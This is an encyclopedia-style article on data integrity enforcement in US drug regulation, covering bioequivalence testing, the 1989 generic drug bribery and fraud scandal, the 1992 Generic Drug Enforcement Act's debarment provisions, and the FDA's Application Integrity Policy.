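# Data integrity enforcement in pharmaceutical regulation

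## Why drug regulators depend on data the applicant produces

Data integrity enforcement in pharmaceutical regulation is the set of rules, inspections and penalties that drug regulators use to try to make sure a company's data truthfully record the tests behind them. Data integrity means that data are accurate, complete and reliable from their creation to their archiving. The field grew out of a division of labor in which the regulator decides whether a drug may go on sale and the company that wants to sell it does the testing. That company, called the applicant or sponsor, chooses and pays the laboratories and is responsible for the data no matter who produced them.

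In the United States, a company first tests its drug and then sends the evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists review it, according to FDA's *Development & Approval Process*. The agency does limited research on drug standards, but it does not test the drugs itself. Most of the evidence the European Medicines Agency (EMA) sees on a medicine also comes from studies that the developer funded, and EMA can ask for inspections to check how the developer ran them.

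A reviewer works from the applicant's own files. The reviewer can spot a weak argument based on true data, such as one that relies on a trial with too few patients, but false data behind a sound argument is much harder to catch. Any surviving record that would contradict the files is in a notebook or on a laboratory computer somewhere else.

A second trial gives some protection against false results. The FDA long expected two well-designed trials for a new drug, to guard against chance or bias in the first. In February 2026, two of its senior officials, Martin Makary and Vinay Prasad, announced a new default of one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *One and Done*, the statute had allowed this since 1997. BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 reached the market on a single pivotal trial. The change is therefore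 smaller than it sounds, but when there is only one trial, regulators have no second result that might contradict a false one.

### The generic route

The law requires far less evidence for generic drugs than for new ones. Congress created the current approval route in 1984 with the Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act, commonly called the Hatch-Waxman Act. A company that wants to copy an approved drug files an abbreviated new drug application (ANDA), which names the brand drug and relies on the FDA's earlier finding that it is safe and effective. The company does not repeat the clinical trials.

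A generic drug applicant must generally show bioequivalence as well as acceptable manufacture. FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) gives the legal definition, which is that at the same dose and under similar conditions, the rate and extent of the generic's absorption do not differ significantly from those of the brand. The reasoning is that if the same molecule reaches the blood at the same speed and in the same amount, it will have the same effects, so the brand's trials can count for the generic.

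For many generics, a study of blood levels in a few dozen healthy volunteers takes the place of trials in hundreds or thousands of patients. This saves a great deal of money and spares patients a needless repeat of earlier trials, but nobody tests before approval whether the generic makes sick people better. If the blood-level data are false, little else in the application would reveal it. Laboratory tests are enough for some products, but the FDA found at least one blood-level study in about half of the ANDAs it received over a recent 12-year period.

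### The path of one figure

Studies comparing a generic drug with the original usually use a crossover design, in which each volunteer takes both products in random order, with a gap long enough for the first dose to leave the body. The FDA recommends 12 to 18 blood samples per person per dose for most drugs. At 15 samples per dose, a hypothetical study of 24 people would produce 720 tubes of blood.

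In the clinic, a nurse draws the blood, notes the time, separates the plasma and labels the tube. The nurse's entry is a source record, the first recording of an observation, and anyone can later check a reported figure against it. But a dishonest clinic can invent an entry for a visit that never took place, or give a volunteer the brand tablet and record it as the generic. It can also misuse the rules for excluding volunteers. For example, statisticians should exclude a volunteer who vomits soon after a dose, so a false note about vomiting would remove an inconvenient result while appearing to follow the rules.

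The tube then goes into a freezer and travels on dry ice to the analytical laboratory, often at a different company. Between the freezer and the instrument, someone can swap volunteer 14's generic tube for the brand tube from the other period, or dilute the plasma to lower a high reading. *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications* (Ren, 2026), by a deputy division director in the FDA's bioequivalence office, lists suspected switching and dilution among the anomalies reviewers look for, along with questionable repeat analyses.

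A liquid chromatograph separates the drug from the plasma, a mass spectrometer detects it as a peak on a graph, and software converts the peak's area into a concentration, such as 412 nanograms per milliliter. Analysts may have a good reason to run a sample again or to redraw the line where a peak begins and ends. They may also do it because 412 was not the result they wanted, then keep the second value and delete the first file. In its draft guidance *Data Integrity for In Vivo Bioavailability and Bioequivalence Studies* (2024), FDA therefore recommends that laboratories set objective criteria for repeats in advance, and that they keep and review audit trails, the automatic logs of who created, changed or deleted a record. FDA treats steps where a person decides what to record, report or keep as riskier than automated ones.

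The individual readings are then reduced to summary measures. If 412 is volunteer 14's highest reading after the generic, it becomes that person's maximum concentration (Cmax), which reflects how fast the drug is absorbed. All the readings together give the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how much is absorbed. A statistician combines the values of all 24 volunteers into one ratio of generic to brand for Cmax and one for AUC. Someone can still change a number while copying it from the laboratory's files into the report. Ren describes a case, with hypothetical data, in which reviewers found different concentrations for the same volunteer in different reports, and the study failed once they had the corrected values.

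The application is the last stage, and the easiest thing to falsify in it is the number of attempts. A company can run a study three times and submit only the success without misreporting any individual sample. The FDA requires applicants to submit every bioequivalence study on the same formulation, including pilots and failures, and to explain why each failure occurred. Compliance is hard to check from the application alone, because nothing in it shows that a study was left out.

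The reviewer gets more than the two ratios. Applicants should send the concentrations for all volunteers at all time points. They may not remove a result merely because it is a statistical outlier; they need a note from the time of the study that documents a breach of the protocol. The reviewer can look for odd patterns in these data and, if there are any, ask for a for-cause inspection, which the agency orders because of a specific suspicion. But only the source records can show whether the tubes matched their labels.

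### The bioequivalence test in numbers

The standard test uses a 90% confidence interval, a range that allows for the play of chance in a small sample. To pass, the whole interval for the generic-to-brand ratio must lie between 80.00% and 125.00%. Statisticians work with logarithms, on which scale the two limits are equally far from 100% (1 divided by 0.80 is 1.25). For a balanced crossover the interval is

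ln(ratio) ± t × s × √(2/n)

where n is the number of volunteers, s is the variation within one person from one occasion to the next, and t is a standard multiplier that depends on n. With 24 volunteers t is 1.717. With s at 0.20, or roughly 20% variation, the part after the ± sign comes to 0.099. Converting back from logarithms gives the following results for three invented studies.

| Product in the test arm | Observed ratio | 90% confidence interval | Result |
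|---|---|---|---|
| Generic A | 95% | 86.03% to 104.90% | Pass |
| Generic B | 88% | 79.69% to 97.17% | Fail |
| The brand drug itself | 100% | 90.56% to 110.42% | Pass |

Generic B's ratio of 88% is well inside the limits, but the product fails because the lower end of its interval is about a third of a percentage point below the lower limit. The legitimate remedy is a bigger study. With 48 volunteers and the same ratio and variation, the interval would narrow to about 82% to 94% and the product would pass. Ren therefore finds it telling that products passed in small studies at a suspect laboratory after failing in larger ones elsewhere.

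The dishonest remedy is much cheaper. Suppose that volunteer 14 absorbed only 70% as much from Generic B as from the brand, which is not unusual with this much variation. If someone swaps that volunteer's generic and brand samples and leaves the other 23 volunteers' samples alone, the 70% becomes 143%. The overall ratio then rises to about 91%, the interval moves to roughly 82% to 100%, and Generic B passes.

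A clumsier exchange of samples can be visible in a study's results. Ren describes a real study in which two groups of volunteers took the products at the same clinic, one group a week after the other. The ratio of generic to brand for peak concentration (Cmax) was 2.86 in the first group of 30 people and 0.32 in the second group of 56. No product delivers nearly three times the brand's peak one week and a third of it the next. The two ratios are also nearly reciprocals, as one would expect if someone had swapped the samples in one group. The applicant offered to repeat the study elsewhere but did not explain the difference.

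The last row of the table shows the surest way to cheat, which is to secretly use the brand as the test tablet. Each volunteer then takes the same product twice. A person's absorption varies a little from day to day, but these differences are random and mostly cancel out across the group, so the ratio comes out near 1. A company that does this has almost no chance of failing and learns nothing about its own tablet. Some generic makers did this in the scandal that broke in 1989. Companies must now keep samples of both study products for five years so that inspectors can test them.

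### Falsification, negligence and error

Falsification means inventing, altering, swapping or omitting data so that the record misstates what happened. It differs from a mistake in what the person knew, which is rarely clear from a single wrong number because honest error, negligence and falsification can all produce the same figure. A technician who puts a volunteer's tube in the wrong rack after a long shift has made an honest error. If the laboratory has no procedure for matching tubes to labels and has ignored earlier mix-ups, the same slip results from negligence. If the technician moved the tube after seeing the first result, it is falsification.

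The direction of the errors is often the best clue to whether data were falsified. Honest errors help the applicant about as often as they hurt, while falsified data tend to favor a pass. This clue is imperfect, because a laboratory that makes only honest errors can still bias its results by correcting only the ones that hurt the applicant.

The FDA's 2024 draft also distinguishes data integrity from data quality, which it defines as data meeting the applicable standards and suiting their purpose. If a freezer breaks down and staff record exactly what happened, the samples may be worthless, but the record is sound. Fabricated data lack integrity, yet they often look excellent in quality.

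Intent matters less in deciding on a drug than in deciding on punishment. In the case of the two groups, the FDA said it rejected the laboratory's studies because nobody could ensure that the data were reliable. It did not need to establish who had moved which tube.

### Good-practice rules and inspections

Three sets of rules govern how companies make and test drugs. Good manufacturing practice covers the methods, facilities and controls a company uses to make, pack and store a drug. US law treats a drug as adulterated if its maker breaks these rules (FDA, 2026, draft guidance). Good clinical practice is the international standard for designing, conducting, recording and reporting studies in people, so that the studies are ethical and the results credible. Good laboratory practice applies to nonclinical safety studies, mostly in animals and in cell or tissue samples.

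Inspectors check compliance on site. If they see conditions that in their judgment may break the law, they list them on a Form 483, which they give to the firm's management and discuss with senior staff at the end of the visit. The FDA warns companies that the list is not exhaustive and that they must also correct related problems it omits. The form is not a final decision, and the agency weighs it together with the inspectors' full report, the evidence they collected and any reply from the firm. A drug manufacturer does not have to reply, but the agency will not ordinarily delay a warning letter to consider a reply that arrives after 15 business days.

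The FDA then gives the inspection one of three classifications, defined in its *Inspections Database Frequently Asked Questions*. "No action indicated" means the facility's compliance is acceptable, usually without a Form 483. "Voluntary action indicated" means inspectors found objectionable conditions but the agency trusts the firm to correct them. "Official action indicated" (OAI) means compliance is unacceptable and the agency recommends regulatory or administrative action. According to the FDA, the inspector makes the first classification, and a center or compliance unit within the agency makes the final one.

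An OAI classification applies to the site, so the FDA must decide separately what to do about the drugs that depend on the site's data. Ren reports that in the case of the two groups, inspectors found a laboratory notebook listing pairs of volunteers with nearly identical blood curves, and the FDA classified the site as OAI. Reviewers then checked every ANDA with a study from that laboratory, including those for drugs already on sale, and the agency told the applicants to repeat the studies elsewhere.

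## The 1989 generic drug scandal and the law that followed

In 1989, five years after Congress created a shorter approval process for generic drugs, the public learned that some manufacturers had bribed FDA reviewers and put false data in their applications. The scandal led to dozens of convictions and to a law that lets the FDA ban people and companies from the approval process.

### Bribes for faster approval

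Companies paid the bribes mainly to get their drugs approved faster. James Ritz, an investigator who joined the criminal inquiry in 1991, explained in an FDA (2001) oral history that the first generic copy of a drug to win approval usually took most of the generic market, and a competitor that came even a month later got far less. By 1987 fewer brand patents were expiring, so companies competed harder over each one. An industry analyst quoted in Associated Press' *Generic Drug Industry Still Facing Fallout Of Probe* (1992) blamed the cheating on this competition.

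Late in 1987 some companies noticed that competitors were getting faster reviews and approvals. They complained, but the FDA would not investigate without proof, according to a former official of its generics program who writes for the consulting firm Lachman Consultants. Mylan Laboratories, a Pittsburgh company frustrated by its lack of approvals, hired a private investigator that year. He searched the trash of Charles Chang, an FDA review chemist, and found evidence that Chang had accepted furniture and a free trip from the generic drug maker American Therapeutics.

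Accounts differ on what the FDA did next. The former official remembers the evidence going to the agency and starting the investigation. Ritz, who learned part of the story later, told the FDA interviewers that officials had passed the complaint around without acting on it, and that the complainants then went to Congress. He also said the agency had glossed over signs that generics reviewers and companies were too close around 1980. In 1988 the oversight subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, under John Dingell of Michigan, opened an inquiry. Federal prosecutors in Baltimore ran the criminal investigation.

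They found that Raju Vegesna, the head of American Therapeutics, had paid more than $60,000 to four FDA officials. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet names them as Chang, David Brancato, Jan Sturm and Walter Kletch. Pink Sheet reported that in April 1987 Vegesna gave Sturm $10,000 for trade secrets Sturm had taken from the agency's files, and that American Therapeutics later won approval for some of the same drugs. Three of the company's products were the first generic versions on the market. Chang took more than $78,000 in all from various companies. The FDA was supposed to review applications in the order it received them, but Chang and others changed the order and gave favored companies' files to the faster reviewers, according to Ritz.

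One reviewer found $20,000 in an envelope that a visitor had left on his desk and reported it right away. The four who took money pleaded guilty and served no time in jail. Chang received a year of work release, a $10,000 fine, probation and 1,000 hours of community service, according to Pink Sheet. A court also convicted Marvin Seife, who had run the generics division, of perjury.

In *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), the FDA reported that every company that had paid the agency's employees had also submitted fraudulent data, even though a company could have paid for a quick review of an honest application.

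### Brand capsules tested as generics

The best-known fraud involved Dyazide, a SmithKline blood pressure drug that combines hydrochlorothiazide and triamterene. Vitarine Pharmaceuticals and Bolar Pharmaceutical each passed off Dyazide as its own product in a bioequivalence study, though some accounts name only Vitarine and others only Bolar.

Vitarine recalled its copy of Dyazide on June 1, 1989, and admitted that the capsules in its tests had contained the brand-name drug, according to Los Angeles Times' *FDA Seeks Ban on Generic Drugs From 2 Firms*. That June, staff at PharmaKinetics, the contract laboratory that had tested Bolar's version, wrote that the contents of the test sample were a darker yellow than other Bolar samples, though not as dark as Dyazide. In August, Bolar still insisted that it had not disguised Dyazide as its own drug, according to Pink Sheet's *SmithKline Attacks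 Generic Substitution for Dyazide*. By December 1990, two Bolar executives had pleaded guilty to felonies over the falsified Dyazide data, according to a subcommittee memo quoted in Pink Sheet. The former official at Lachman Consultants says the company emptied brand capsules into Bolar shells.

PharmaKinetics had caught Bolar attempting a product substitution as early as 1982. The laboratory's president gave Bolar another chance, a decision the subcommittee called regrettable. The laboratory was in an awkward position, because a company that reports a customer to the FDA is likely to lose that customer and perhaps others.

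Bolar had a strong financial reason to get a Dyazide copy approved. It sold more than $65 million worth of the copy between February 1988 and April 1989, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Drug Company President Charged with Fixing Price of Generic Drug* (1992). But Dyazide was hard to copy honestly, because the body absorbed its triamterene poorly and unevenly. Dyazide's label listed absorption as about 50%. In a January 1990 letter reported by the Pink Sheet, Dingell cited a SmithKline study that found only about 30%, and an earlier one that found about 25% for the copies Bolar and Vitarine were selling.

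The copies delivered half of what they should have according to the label's figure, but about 83% according to the measured figure, which is inside the 80% to 125% limits. A ratio that close to the limit can still fail, as Generic B's did, and these two figures came from separate studies, so they don't establish whether the copies were equivalent. Dingell suggested that even one lot of Dyazide might fail a comparison with another. The copies may therefore have been closer to the original than the fraud implied, but the companies' studies could not show this because the companies had tested the wrong capsules.

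Bolar recalled its generic version of Dyazide at the end of January 1990, which left SmithKline without a generic competitor. The first legitimate copy, from Geneva Pharmaceuticals, was approved two years and four months after Geneva applied. Citeline's *Geneva Pharmaceuticals Has First Legitimate AB-Rated Generic Dyazide* reports that the FDA had demanded extra tests partly because of Bolar's and Vitarine's fraud. The fraud therefore also harmed an honest applicant and its customers.

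### A sample switched during an inspection

Par Pharmaceutical sold a copy of Maxzide, another brand with the same two ingredients. In July 1989 an FDA investigator asked Par for tablets from the batch it had used in its bioequivalence study. On July 6 R. K. Patel, a Par founder, reportedly substituted tablets from current production. Another Par official saw the switch, and a senior executive, Jeffrey Levine, heard about it the same day. The company told the FDA on July 21 and recalled the drug three days later, according to Citeline's *PAR's Generic Version of Maxzide Recalled July 24 Due to Sample Switch*.

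Dingell guessed that Par had used the brand-name drug in its study, as Vitarine had. The FDA suggested instead that Patel wanted to hide a missing ingredient, sodium bicarbonate, in the study tablets. The subcommittee's memo of December 1990 mentions Patel's part in reformulating the drug, which fits the FDA's explanation better. Either way, the study tablets differed from the ones Par was selling, so the study was not evidence about the drug patients took.

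Dingell, who was usually harsh on the FDA, conceded that a routine inspection would probably have missed this fraud. Par's admissions came after the agency's deputy commissioner started a special investigation.

### Invented batch and stability records

Many of the false records concerned the biobatch, the batch from which a company takes tablets for its bioequivalence study. The study's results apply to the drug on sale only if the company makes that drug the same way it made the biobatch. If the company changes the recipe after the study, it may have to repeat the study, which takes time and money.

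Par's record for a muscle relaxant showed a biobatch of 50,000 tablets, but its raw material records showed enough for only 25,000. Par told the FDA that someone might have falsified the record to hide a halved production run. Halsey Drug recorded a biobatch made before the raw materials had arrived. Chelsea Laboratories often rewrote its biobatch records before applying for approval, to describe procedures it had not used. The FDA gave nine of Chelsea's drugs a BX rating, which means the data are insufficient to treat a generic as equivalent to the brand.

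Some companies kept two sets of production records. Ritz described tablets that crumbled in the press when a company moved from small test batches to full production. Workers ground them up, added more magnesium stearate than the application allowed, and pressed them again. They recorded what they had actually done on pages they hid from inspectors. In one case, an informant wore a hidden recorder for investigators, and the owner told him that a change to a heart drug was simply a business decision.

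Companies support a drug's expiry date with stability data, which they collect by storing the drug and measuring its strength at intervals. The subcommittee also reported that Pharmafair had apparently invented stability results to answer a letter from the FDA, and that Barre-National had reported its successes with a skin lotion and left out the failures. The former official at Lachman Consultants recalls that reviewers would ask a company for stability data and receive them by fax within hours, and that they could not explain at the time how the data came so quickly.

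The Par and Halsey cases show how investigators could expose a false batch record by comparing it with a stock record kept for another purpose, which a forger would also have to remember to change. But when the FDA asked suspect companies to check their own applications, many auditors compared only the records they had at hand. Paul Vogel, who led the agency's enforcement on generics, warned at a hearing in December 1990 that such audits risked "confirming that false records corroborate each other." The FDA checked the first four audits that a consultant had done for American Therapeutics and found that all four had missed false information or discrepancies.

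Vogel therefore urged Par to interview the people named in its records. Many would not talk. By then more than 40 employees of Par and its subsidiary Quad had hired criminal lawyers.

### Whether the drugs were safe

In August 1989 officials said they had no evidence that the fraud had compromised the safety of any drug. The FDA was already inspecting 11 companies under suspicion, and it added 20 other leading manufacturers to the inspections. It also moved to take three of Par's drugs and 25 of Vitarine's off the market permanently.

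That November, FDA commissioner Frank Young told the subcommittee that the 30 leading generic drugs, which made up 76% of the market, were safe. At least seven of the top 20 generic companies showed signs of fraud or serious manufacturing flaws, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Report on Generic Drug Firms Finds Fraud but No ‘Poison Pills’*.

This was good evidence against widespread danger, but it did not cover every drug or every kind of harm. A laboratory can confirm that a tablet contains the right amount of drug without learning how much reaches a patient's blood, which the false studies had concealed. Ritz thought a somewhat weak tablet might not matter much for common medicines, but he was more worried about heart drugs with a narrow margin between too little and too much.

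Even without fraud, a marketed generic could turn out not to be equivalent to the brand-name drug. In December 1989, tests showed that a generic version of the cancer drug Megace was not equivalent, apparently because its maker had changed the source of its raw materials after producing the biobatch, the batch used in equivalence testing.

The inspections also had limits. Mutual Pharmaceutical was one of four companies where the FDA found no serious problems in 1989. In May 1992 a former production manager told prosecutors about manufacturing problems there, and the prosecutors learned that Mutual had been using unapproved ingredients and hiding this with false records.

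### The count of convictions

The investigation lasted years, so counts of the companies and people involved vary by date. By March 1990, the FDA had found false data at companies including Bolar, Vitarine, Par, Quad, Superpharm and Quantum, Pink Sheet reported. The minority staff of Dingell's committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee, later reviewed the legal aftermath in *FDA's Faulty Safeguards Against Corruption* (2008).

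| Date of count | People and companies | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 1990 | At least six companies with falsified data | Pink Sheet |
| July 1991 | Four FDA employees who took gratuities, eleven companies that falsified data | FDA guide |
| Passage of the 1992 Act | 26 guilty pleas and convictions | House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| October 1992 | 29 individuals, seven drug companies and one laboratory convicted; $20 million in fines | Associated Press |
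| Final tally | 70 individuals and 22 companies convicted; over $50 million in fines | Lachman Consultants |

Ritz put the totals higher, at about 140 prosecutions of individuals and 35 of companies up to his retirement at the end of 1999. He was speaking from memory, counted some people more than once and included later cases against brand-name companies, so the final tally in the table is the better guide to convictions in the scandal itself.

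The former official at Lachman Consultants puts the number of withdrawn applications in the hundreds. Bolar pleaded guilty to 20 criminal charges in February 1991, paid $10 million in fines and had to withdraw all its approved generic applications. At the end of 1990, Vitarine was still contesting the FDA's attempt to withdraw 20 of its approvals. It had already lost ten others.

### Debarment under the 1992 Act

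During the scandal, the FDA could refuse or withdraw an application that contained false data, but it could not ban the company that had sent it. In September 1991, the FDA announced what became its Application Integrity Policy, a way to suspend scientific review of a suspect company's applications. It noted at the time that a bill to let it ban companies had failed in the previous Congress. Dingell and two colleagues introduced a new bill that year. The House passed it 413 to 0, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on May 13, 1992.

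The U.S. Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992 created a ban called debarment. The FDA must impose it after serious convictions (mandatory debarment) and may impose it in lesser cases (permissive debarment).

| | Companies | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory debarment | Federal felony related to the development or approval of a generic application | Federal felony related to the development, approval or other regulation of any drug |
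| Length | 1 to 10 years; permanent for a repeat within 10 years | Permanent |
| Permissive debarment | Mainly federal misdemeanors and state felonies related to a generic application | Similar crimes related to any drug, some other crimes of dishonesty, and some conduct without a conviction |
| Length | Up to 5 years | Up to 5 years |
| Effect | No submitting or helping to submit generic applications | No work of any kind for a company with an approved or pending drug application |

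The Act forbids debarred individuals from providing services to a drug company "in any capacity," so a debarred chemist cannot take a job even in the mailroom. Every drug application must include a promise that the applicant did not and will not use a debarred person in connection with it. Generic applicants must also list relevant convictions from the previous five years, including those of affiliated people who worked on the application.

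The FDA can debar some people who have not been convicted. It can debar those who materially participated in another person's crime, if their conduct gives reason to believe that they may break drug rules again. It can also debar senior managers who knew what a convicted colleague was doing, knew it was illegal, and neither reported it nor took other suitable action within a reasonable time. A manager who deliberately avoided finding out counts as having known. Anyone facing debarment can have a hearing and then go to court.

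The Act also lets the FDA debar individuals for convictions from before the Act was passed, as long as the conviction is no more than five years old when the agency starts proceedings. Over about two years, the FDA used this power to debar 32 people convicted in the scandal. For companies, debarment is mandatory only for convictions after May 13, 1992. Bolar had pleaded guilty 15 months earlier, so the FDA could choose whether to debar it. The agency permanently debarred Bolar's co-founder and chief executive, Robert Shulman, in 1993 but did not debar the company.

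### Ending a ban early

A debarred company can apply to have its ban lifted if new owners, managers or procedures have corrected the causes of the offense and audits show that its applications are free of fraud. After a mandatory debarment, this takes at least a year. The ban can end sooner if the company shows that its board and senior managers did not authorize or recklessly tolerate the crime, that it removed everyone involved from drug development and approval work, that it cooperated fully, and that it acted to limit any harm to the public.

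Under the Act, an individual's permanent ban can end only if a court reverses the conviction or the person gives "substantial assistance" to investigations or prosecutions. For such assistance, the FDA can shorten the ban to as little as one year. Prosecutors in fraud cases need insiders, and this provision gives banned insiders a reason to help.

FDA officials can disagree over the provision. Pink Sheet's *Former Generic Industry Exec Who Went Undercover For DOJ No Longer Debarred* describes an executive debarred in 1993 who had helped the Justice Department investigate others. The FDA lifted his ban, although its Office of Regulatory Affairs had wanted to refuse him.

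### Civil penalties and withdrawn approvals

Debarment usually depends on a criminal conviction, which can take years. For faster enforcement, the Act also lets the FDA fine an individual up to $250,000 and a company up to $1 million for each violation, after a hearing but without a criminal trial. Violations include knowingly making a false statement about an important fact in a generic application, bribing an official, destroying the government's evidence, obstructing an investigation and employing a debarred person. Someone whose information leads to a fine can receive up to half of it, to a maximum of $250,000, unless they took a material part in the wrongdoing.

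During a criminal investigation, the FDA can refuse to approve a company's generic drugs for up to 18 months, and for up to 18 more if prosecutors bring charges. It must first find bribery or a pattern of false statements, and there must be a significant question about the approval process or the data. If the misconduct involved two or more generics, the FDA must stop their distribution. If it cannot tell which drugs were affected, but a significant number may have been, it must stop distribution of all the company's generics. It can make exceptions to prevent a shortage.

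The FDA must also withdraw any generic approval that a company "obtained, expedited, or otherwise facilitated" through bribery, fraud or an important false statement. A drug can therefore lose its approval even if its data are true and the bribe only sped up its review. To make such favors easier to spot, the Act requires the agency to record which chemistry and bioequivalence reviewers received each generic application and when, and to release the record after approval.

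### Why parts of the Act cover only generics

Debarment of individuals applies to work on any drug, but debarment of companies and the new withdrawal power apply only to generic applications. The civil penalties also apply only to generic applications, except those for employing a debarred person or working while debarred, which cover companies with an application for any drug. The Act's opening findings partly explain this, since they describe "significant corruption" in the approval of generics but do not mention corruption in the approval of brand-name drugs. The House report also presented the bill as a response to illegal activities in generic applications, and one of the bill's aims was to restore consumers' confidence in generic drugs.

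Evidence already suggested that the problem extended beyond generic drugs. In a September 1991 notice, FDA said it had recently found untrue statements in applications for innovative animal drugs, and it refused to limit its own policy to generics. Ritz later recalled that his task force had also prosecuted brand-name companies, including Warner-Lambert, which he believed had paid an $11 million fine over falsified applications.

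In 2008, the committee's minority staff criticized an odd result of this limit. If a generic company and a brand-name company are both convicted of falsifying data in an application, the FDA can debar only the generic company. Joe Barton, the committee's senior Republican, introduced a bill that year to give the agency the missing powers, FDA Law Blog (2008) reported.

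## How the FDA's Application Integrity Policy works

Under the Application Integrity Policy (AIP) of 1991, the FDA stops its scientific review of a suspect company's applications until it is satisfied that the data are reliable. The policy came from the generic drug investigations, in which the FDA usually found that a company with fraud or discrepancies in one application had more in its others, according to the agency's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991). Checking only the applications with known fraud would have missed these other problems.

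The policy is a directive to FDA managers about using powers they already had. It does not legally bind companies or the agency. FDA's *Application Integrity Policy* added detailed instructions for staff in 1998.

### What counts as a wrongful act

The FDA uses the term "wrongful act" for anything an applicant does that could undermine the agency's review. Bribery and fraudulent applications are obvious examples, but the 1998 procedures also include submitting data that are unreliable because of a pattern of errors, even if the cause is incompetence, negligence or poor operating procedures. The FDA does not have to show that anyone meant to deceive it. In 1991, one commenter asked for an exemption for unintentional false statements, and the FDA replied that sloppiness can make data unreliable too.

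Wrongful acts also include untrue statements of material fact, and an omission can count as one. A company that leaves a failed bioequivalence study out of its application can fall under the policy even if every number it submits is correct. A company can also make an untrue statement in a letter, telephone call or meeting. Before invoking the AIP over such a statement, the FDA should determine in writing that the fact was material.

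The FDA treats the acts of an applicant's employees and agents as the applicant's own. In 1991, two commenters wanted the policy to exclude false data from contractors when the applicant had not known about the false data. The FDA did not agree to a general exclusion. It considers where the false data came from, whether the applicant knew or should have known, and whether the same source supplied data for other applications.

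The FDA should generally have evidence of a "pattern or practice" of wrongful acts, serious enough to cast real doubt on the data, before it invokes the AIP. A pattern means more than one error or act involving something important to the evaluation, but a practice can be a single act, so one sufficiently serious act can be enough.

### From suspicion to suspension

The process often starts when a reviewer or inspector notices something wrong. The FDA tells its employees to report every suspected wrongful act and not to assume that an incident is isolated. Reviewers should not tell the company about their suspicions, or ask it to correct the problem, unless the compliance office directs them to. Investigators then try to find out how far the misconduct extends. Meanwhile, the FDA should not approve an application with unresolved doubts about its data, whether or not it later invokes the AIP.

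If the investigators find enough evidence, they recommend applying the AIP to the FDA center responsible for the product, such as the center for drugs, biological products or medical devices. The center's director signs a letter to the company describing what the agency found and listing the affected applications. In the letter, the director also asks the company to state within ten days what it will do about each application. The company may choose to withdraw some.

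Reviewers then stop work on the affected applications, a step called deferral of scientific review. They may continue to a logical stopping point, but they should not tell the company about any deficiencies they find. Deferral can also cover applications the company files after the date of the letter.

During the deferral, the FDA carries out a validity assessment, in which it determines the extent of the wrongful acts, inspects the company and reviews the company's own audit. If the agency finds that fraud has made the data unreliable, it can refuse a pending application or start to withdraw an existing approval. Otherwise, the application waits until the FDA resumes review, which it calls revoking the AIP.

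The wait can be expensive even for a company that submitted an honest application. In 1991, some commenters feared that a company could lose the valuable first approval of a generic because of an unfounded suspicion. FDA answered that the first application it receives is not guaranteed to be the first it approves.

### How the FDA decides which applications to suspend

Suppose a company has ten pending applications. Its laboratory at Site A produced the stability data for applications 1 to 6, and its laboratory at Site B produced those for 7 to 10. Inspectors discover that someone at Site A fabricated results in applications 1 and 2. How widely the FDA should apply the policy depends on who was responsible and what else they could have affected.

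| What the investigation finds | Applications under the AIP | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst acted alone and worked only on applications 1, 2 and 3 | 1 to 3 | The analyst could not have affected the others |
| A supervisor told Site A's analysts to replace failing results | 1 to 6 | All data from the site are in doubt |
| Head office knew, or both sites use the same inadequate procedures | 1 to 10 | The cause may have affected every application |

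The FDA has no formula for this, so the table shows reasonable outcomes. In the second case, the agency would ordinarily refuse applications 1 and 2. Applications 3 to 6 would wait, even though nobody had found a false number in them. Applications 7 to 10 would continue through review. If auditors quickly cleared application 3, it would normally still have to wait, because the FDA should revoke the AIP for all the affected applications at once.

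If only application 1 contained false data, the FDA would usually deal with the problem through ordinary review, for example by refusing the application. Under its procedures, the FDA uses the AIP only when ordinary review is inadequate. This could be because the company has no working system for checking what it submits, or because its staff are poorly trained, incompetent or untrustworthy.

### Exceptions for important drugs

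Suspending every affected application could hurt patients, so the FDA can make an exception for a product that promises a major medical advance, is medically necessary or is in short supply. In 1991 it cited AIDS drugs as an example of products that could still receive priority. Under an exception, the FDA can review and even approve an application while the AIP remains in force.

FDA also allows staff to keep reviewing reports of side effects and changes that make a drug's label more protective. Staff can keep reviewing applications to test drugs in people, unless the wrongful acts cast doubt on those applications too.

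A suspension can affect other companies if their applications rely on the suspended company's data. The FDA may review these applications, but it should not approve them until it has resolved the doubts about the shared data. Usually the other company must replace the data or have them audited and validated.

### How a company recovers

The company must take four main steps: cooperate with federal investigators, remove the people involved from authority over FDA matters, commission an internal review with outside help, and commit in writing to a corrective action plan. It can move those people to other work or put them on leave instead of firing them. FDA acknowledged that it could not compel a company to do any of this under the policy, but a company that refuses will find it hard to get its reviews restarted.

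FDA's *Points to Consider for Internal Reviews and Corrective Action Operating Plans* (1991) explains how the outside review should work. The consultant should have no past involvement in the activities under audit and should have complete freedom to investigate. The company should not alter the consultant's reports, including drafts, and the final report should state how many drafts there were and where to find them. The policy requires the consultant's reports to reach the FDA and the company at the same time, so the company cannot negotiate a milder version first.

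Paul Vogel warned in 1990 that auditors were checking false records against other false records. The guidance addresses this weakness by recommending that consultants compare production records with time cards, vacation records and equipment purchases. A time card could show, for example, that an operator was on vacation on the day he supposedly mixed a batch. Consultants should also interview suppliers, look for private records and ask employees to identify their own signatures. The FDA still does its own investigation instead of accepting the consultant's findings on trust.

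The corrective plan must explain what went wrong, who is responsible for each correction and when it will be finished. It should include an ethics program and, where appropriate, recalls or new tests of products already on sale. The company's chief executive or another top official signs a commitment to the plan. FDA inspectors then return to check whether the company has carried out the plan and whether its data are reliable.

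If an application contains fraudulent data, the company normally has to submit a new application instead of amending the original. The new application has to identify the false parts of the original, and the chief executive or equivalent must certify that the new one is true and accurate. This usually applies even if the false data came from a minor study. An amendment may be enough to correct an honest error.

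One commenter objected that no executive can personally know everything in an application. FDA agreed, but said the person who signs is responsible for making sure the company has procedures to keep its data reliable. A chief executive who certifies an application without checking for those procedures therefore cannot use ignorance of the details as an excuse.

### The list has had no additions since 2011

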